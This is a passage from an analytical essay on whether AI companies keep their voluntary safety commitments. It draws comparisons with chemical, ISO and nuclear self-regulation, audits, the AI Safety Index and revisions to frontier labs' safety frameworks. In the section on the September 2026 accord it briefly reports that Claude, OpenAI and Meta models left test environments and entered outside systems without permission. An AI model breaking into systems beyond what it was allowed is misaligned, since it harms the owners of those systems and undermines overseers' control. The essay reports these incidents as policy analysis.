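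The industry defended itself in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. Since 2005 all members have needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a much vaguer promise to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement came from the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, which had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders.

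Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for evidence of change in more than 600 documents from 128 of the companies. Two years after the statement, most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said signing did not require any changes. No company tied its directors' pay to the treatment of employees or communities. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

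But a sincere company might also have had nothing to change. The Business Roundtable says the best chief executives had long run their companies this way. Bebchuk and Tallarita can't rule this out, because they studied only signatories and examined those companies' documents rather than how the companies treated people.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to match the signatories in size, profitability, growth and other traits. They checked which companies had broken federal rules in 2018 or 2020. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have at least one violation. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones, and it did not narrow after the signing. One year of follow-up is short, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic,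 but using two years on each side of the signing gave similar results.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories had better ratings for human rights and for their treatment of employees and communities, and still had them in 2021. Signing also predicted a rise in community and workforce ratings but not in environmental ratings, though the workforce result was fragile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia.

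The ratings are weak evidence. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ratings, but they cite research showing that these reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it obeys the law. Anyone who ranks AI companies by their published safety documents also risks measuring disclosure instead of conduct. Leaving Russia is stronger evidence because it can be expensive. However, Dammann and Lawrence did not control for whether a company had any business in Russia, and large signatories probably had it more often than other companies.

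The two studies also address different questions. Dammann and Lawrence wanted to know whether investors can learn something about a chief executive's values from the decision to sign, which is possible even if signing changes nothing. The lack of improvement in violations matters more for the claim about conduct.

### Two programmes with better results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's environmental effects. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures rather than pollution levels, but a facility must satisfy an outside certifier before it can advertise a certificate. Potoski and Prakash found in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that certification improved compliance with government regulations in a sample of about 3,700 American facilities. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) studied more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found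 that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

The "weak sword" in Potoski and Prakash's title is ISO 14001's weak monitoring and sanctions, so even modest checks may help. They compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation that others can't use. Responsible Care offered a reputation too, but it came with membership of a trade association that lobbied for the industry, so companies had reasons to join that were unrelated to the environment. Some studies of ISO 14001 have found no benefit, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that researchers disagree sharply about whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution at all.

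American nuclear operators went further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

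Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators across the country have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the reactor's insurance. How much this incentive matters is hard to tell, because nearly all the operators were subject to the same inspections and the same law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that this problem is common in industries with few companies. It also applies to AI.

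### How AI compares

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | ISO 14001 | Nuclear inspection | Voluntary AI commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | None required | Certifiers | Industry institute, backed by a regulator | Promised in the September 2026 accord |
| Penalty for falling short | Embarrassment | Loss of the certificate | Possible shutdown | Mostly loss of reputation |
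| Shared liability | No | No | Yes | No |
| Companies involved | More than 100 | Thousands of facilities | Few | Few |
| Competition | Strong | Varies | Limited by regulation | Strong |

AI most resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and they share a reputation. A serious accident at one developer would probably turn the public against all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a shared reputation also tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, and it was not enough. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without reducing the harm.

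Competition is a bigger obstacle in AI than it was in nuclear power. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by showing each other their mistakes. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Independent auditors could avoid this problem, but they could not impose much of a penalty by themselves, and King and Lenox note that antitrust law often prevents an industry from punishing its own members.

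King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) finds that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The accord's auditors could provide the evaluation. The threat of regulation is less certain while the White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

These cases don't prove that audits and penalties would make AI promises work. The successful programmes differed from Responsible Care in many other ways too, and King and Lenox only hypothesize that sanctions by informed outsiders are needed. Measurement may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. Researchers could expose Responsible Care's shortcomings because the law required plants to report their emissions of each chemical, and King and Lenox doubt that anyone could do a similar study in most other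 industries. There is no comparable public record of the risks AI developers create.

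## Audits of whether companies kept their promises

Researchers who check AI companies' promises work mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. The most detailed check so far covers the eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what those companies had published by the end of 2024.

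The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. The seventh commitment, for instance, covers research on the risks AI poses to society. In it, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, support research on making AI safe, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these four promises became an indicator.

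Trust and safety teams deal with misuse of a company's product. To earn the point for empowering them, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned it. The standard for protecting children was lower. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them.

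Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, and they agreed 76 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on interpretation. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on a final score for each.

On average, companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

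Some points were easy to get. One commitment was to mark AI-generated sound and images as such, and companies whose models produced neither got full marks for it. Without that commitment, the average score falls to about 47 percent. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. All 16 also got a point for belonging to an AI safety forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the American government's safety institute. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

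Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed table gives 23 percent, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to the software company Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is counted as a zero in the abstract. The overall average rounds to 53 percent either way.

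### What a zero means

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept the promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies can have good reason not to disclose how they secure their models' weights, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Some signatories also had few weights to protect, since they mostly used other companies' models. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

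A zero for bug bounties is much stronger evidence that a company did nothing than a zero for a commitment it could keep without telling the public. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicise it. Half of the companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34 percent.

A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies said about themselves and ignored leaks and news reports. A company that described a good practice in 2023 and quietly dropped it in 2024 could have kept its point. The researchers chose this method partly for fairness, since it let each company control its own score.

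The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because it includes no scores from before July 2023 and no companies that refused to sign. King and Lenox had both comparisons for chemical plants. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Signing earlier may not explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices. They recommend that companies report what they have done about a promise six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can learn whether the companies would have done the same without promising.

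According to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found more evidence of progress on marking AI-generated content and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) than on sharing information and public reporting. Her results broadly match the later scores, but both depend on the companies' own accounts.

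### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It was the fourth index since 2024 from the institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and "existential safety", which is roughly how well a company is prepared to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The experts had company documents, research papers and news reports up to 3 June 2026, as well as the companies' answers to a survey.

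The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute, and the information on who answered the survey comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
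| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not. This is probably partly because careful companies are more willing to answer questions and partly because answering earns better grades, but the grades can't separate the two effects.

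Small changes in letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI fell more substantially, from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's July *AI Safety Index* (2025) to little more than half that in 2026. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 over the same year, though the indicators also changed.

The companies scored lowest on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

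The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It says it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios notes that several of the experts also have strong concerns about advanced AI. One, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so outsiders cannot check how much one harsh grader affected the results.

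A severe panel would distort the grades more than the ranking. It would mark every company down, so Anthropic's C+ may reflect the panel's standards as much as the company's performance. Severity alone would not put xAI behind Meta, but it could affect the order if the experts cared most about the areas in which some companies are weakest.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its weights, so its customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that open models guard against this because outsiders can examine them. The objection has some merit for indicators about monitoring users, since a developer can't watch a model that runs on someone else's machines. But openness doesn't fully explain Mistral's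 score, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored more than twice as high. A company that releases open models can also publish a safety framework, and the experts recommended that Mistral do so.

The index is also limited as a test of promises because it graded companies against the experts' own views of responsible conduct, not against what the companies had promised. For example, the experts marked Anthropic down for "questionable military engagements", which is a criticism of its conduct rather than a finding that it broke a commitment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

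### Seoul and the late safety reports

In May 2024, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had already made commitments at the White House, and companies that had not, such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The most important commitment was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

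A promise to publish a framework is much easier to audit than a promise to "protect children", because anyone can check whether the framework has been published. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had none two years after the Seoul summit. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would revise it within three months, but took about six.

Most of the leading American developers did publish frameworks, so auditors turned to their contents. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from leaving out known methods. Few of the frameworks quantified how much risk is tolerable or set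 a capability level at which development would stop.

The AI Safety Index makes similar criticisms. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to the decision to release. Five developers, including xAI, published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached, so the documents may have grown longer partly because of the law, not only because of the Seoul commitments.

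Safety reports on individual models are a clearer test of whether companies kept their promises, because each has an obvious due date, the day the model is released to the public. Three of the best-known lapses happened in 2025.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that the report would follow when the model became generally available.
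- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said that none would follow, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public when the model came out.

Whether these were broken promises depends on the wording. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments, which Google and OpenAI signed, covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report on a model that was not at the frontier. Google's explanation is weaker, because the commitments applied based on how powerful a model was, and calling a release experimental changes neither the model's power nor how many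 people use it. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so only its Seoul promises could apply.

The practical problem with all three explanations is that the company alone decided whether its model was experimental, at the frontier or adequately tested. In July 2025, a customer who wanted to know about Grok 4's dangers had to trust Hendrycks's account.

### Where the audits agree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta in both Wang and colleagues' study and the AI Safety Index, although the two were done by different people using different methods and evidence. xAI scores badly wherever it appears. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on 100 indicators of openness, gave it 14 out of 100.

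The order at the top is less certain. OpenAI beat Anthropic on the White House commitments by one indicator, 25 to 24. OpenAI earned two points, and Anthropic none, for the eighth commitment, which was to use AI for society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and to help students and citizens adapt. That commitment has little to do with making AI safe, and without it Anthropic leads 24 to 23.

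IBM's results show how much a company's score can depend on what an audit asks. IBM met 53 percent of the White House indicators, far behind the leading developers. In the 2025 Transparency Index it came first with 95 out of 100, while the members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Many of the index's questions concern training data, compute and how people use a model, and a company can answer them all fully without doing anything about severe risks.

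Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition used new questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek.

A company could easily score 83 percent with Wang and colleagues and get a C on the AI Safety Index, as OpenAI did, because the two assessed different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for a minimal step towards a vague promise, while the panel for the AI Safety Index asked whether the company was ready for AI that might escape human control.

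All these audits give higher scores to companies that disclose more, as did the ratings of the Business Roundtable's signatories. The AI Safety Index also draws on news reports, which can reveal some bad conduct, but none of the auditors could inspect an unreleased model or sit in on the decision to release one. High scores are therefore weak evidence against the conduct claim, while low scores are stronger evidence for it only where the company had promised to publish something or would have gained by doing so.

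### The September 2026 accord

Wang and colleagues thought the main flaw of the 2023 commitments was the lack of any monitoring. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, at least addresses this. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not.

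The accord's four layers are the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the monitoring should cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the board committee should both make sure that the company fixes any problems.

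Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committee is softer. Companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets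 deadline for external auditor*.

The accord is a partial improvement when judged by Wang and colleagues' three recommendations. They recommended precise commitments, and "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is far more precise than "advance privacy". They also recommended that commitments fit the companies making them. The accord's list of six companies, five of which are best known for developing frontier models, meets this recommendation better than a list of 16 that included firms with hardly any models of their own.

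Their third recommendation was that the public should be able to verify the results, and the accord does little to make that possible. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves publishing them. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. An unpublished audit may still lead to better controls, but it barely raises the chance that a broken pledge will be publicly exposed, and a pledge's value as a signal depends on that chance.

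The accord also does not define an independent auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the biggest risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out, but her point is reasonable. Chemical companies could once satisfy Responsible Care by assessing themselves, and an auditor whom the company chose and gave a narrow scope would not be much stricter.

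The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text mentions only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The signatories disagree about how much it achieves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

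The administration has at least kept following up with the companies. By mid-October its task force had told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and the December meeting produced the deadlines. No official body did as much for the 2023 commitments, and outsiders had to reconstruct progress on them from company websites. But the task force depends on the companies' goodwill, unlike the nuclear regulator, which could shut down a plant based on an industry inspection.

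Companies are still making new promises. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anyone auditing these promises as Wang and colleagues audited the White House commitments would first have to work out what would count as breaking them.

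## How the written promises have changed

A company that finds a promise hard to keep can rewrite it before breaking it, and an audit based only on the new text will find nothing wrong. Comparing successive versions can reveal the change. This is easiest with Anthropic, which publishes every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a dated list of changes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

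In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models got ahead of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

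Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

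Anthropic's promise to pause bound the company only as long as its board wanted, because the board could amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

The table lists the main changes apart from the February 2026 rewrite. It draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

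| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
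| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Some rules were loosened after a company failed to follow them. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then doubled the interval between tests, saying the old schedule had made its teams test often instead of well. It seems unlikely that Anthropic changed the rule to hide a three-day delay, though critics can object that it loosened a rule it had just broken.

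The timing of the 2025 changes is more suspicious. Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It withdrew that promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels. In May it activated its level 3 safeguards, having narrowed the level 3 security standard earlier that month. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it.

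Anthropic still introduced the level 3 safeguards, though it wasn't certain that its models had reached the threshold. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

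In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

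The third reason is the strongest, because if the required security does not exist, a promise to wait for it could mean an indefinite pause. Ambiguous thresholds are a weaker reason to drop the promise, because the 2023 policy already allowed for uncertainty by setting its tests to trigger early. Anthropic mostly complained that ambiguous results do little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

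Anthropic also considered keeping the old promise but defining levels 4 and 5 so they would be easy to meet, and decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found such a change much harder to detect.

Anthropic justifies these changes by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". The argument reverses the 2023 footnote. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in version 2.0, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

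Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut safety is greatest in such a race.

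The second situation resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It depends on companies showing each other convincing evidence of their safeguards, which few do.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the old promise with new reporting duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own.

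Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". One was to build a system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it had said from the start that it was moderately confident of success. A goal that a company expects to reach is less valuable to the public than a promise to stop, but this one did produce a result.

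### The first threshold under the new policy

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is to double the pace of progress. For example, if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

This definition has changed too. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. It said the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR considered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR is not a complete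 outsider, since it helped Anthropic develop the original policy when it was called ARC Evals.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the decision was close. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

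On 10 November Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy does not require a pause at this point. Anthropic's plans include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and doing ambitious security research. If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on such models, an outside expert must also review it.

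Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that crossed it without the required safeguards. But that threshold applied to individual models. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met even the current threshold, though it is unsure, so the old promise might not have stopped any training or deployment yet.

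On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said in December 2023 that it would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, it replaced the framework's four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical", and added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

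OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

The argument for the clause is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's strict safeguards may only inconvenience its own customers. But for the same reason, almost any reduction in safeguards would pass the test on overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent, argue that it had added little risk, and still be more protective than the rival. A third company could follow with the same reasoning. One careless release could then lower standards across the industry without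 any company breaking its own rules.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who commented. The clause requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders some protection because a company without this requirement could lower its standards quietly.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum about AI risk, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

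OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, and said it would deal with it through its usage rules instead. But it made the framework stricter by promising to publish reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' capabilities.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones, though it set no conditions as specific as OpenAI's. In September 2025 it made the framework stricter by extending its safety reviews to large-scale use of models within the company. It also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

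In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The promise did not cover a model that gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, so a competitor's careless release could make Meta's own model acceptable, even without a separate clause about competitors.

All four companies have written their competitors' behaviour into their frameworks in some way. The race models would predict this, but it doesn't show whether the companies are looking for an excuse or are worried about real competition.

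### Lost resolve or a more realistic promise

Anthropic may have rewritten its promises in February 2026 because it had become less willing to pause, or it may have been just as willing as before but concluded that it had promised something no single company could do. The new wording would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks of models pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them, and it had just published a report on sabotage risks for its newest model. The requirements that might have forced a pause applied to a separate threshold, for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic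 did not report reaching its current version of that threshold until more than eight months later. The timing is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Anthropic dropped a rule just before it applied.

Anthropic therefore rewrote its promise when it could see the problem coming, but before a particular release depended on the change. This timing fits a company that expected to be unable to keep its promise. It also fits a company that had never intended to make the sacrifices the promise required, and so preferred to withdraw it before anyone could accuse the company of breaking it.

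Anthropic says the old promise had already pushed it to develop better filters and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Those laws give companies another reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so lawyers would advise against making promises there that the company may not keep. This reason probably matters less at Anthropic, which meets such legal requirements through a separate document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

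Whatever Anthropic's motive, outsiders will now rarely be able to show that the company broke its word. Training a model past a threshold without the required safeguards was a clear breach of the old policy, but under the new one Anthropic can do so and explain its reasons in a risk report. Readers can still judge whether the explanation is convincing.

### Mission statements

Mission statements are much vaguer than safety frameworks, but companies have to put some of them in legal documents. OpenAI's non-profit describes its mission every year in its American tax filings. In 2016 it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it had dropped those words by 2018. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to "ensure that artificial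 general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Critics noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. However, OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, and the new sentence closely follows the mission statement in its 2018 charter, which did not include the word either. Its removal is therefore poor evidence that the company's priorities changed. Removing the phrase about financial return matters more, because OpenAI was by then planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders.

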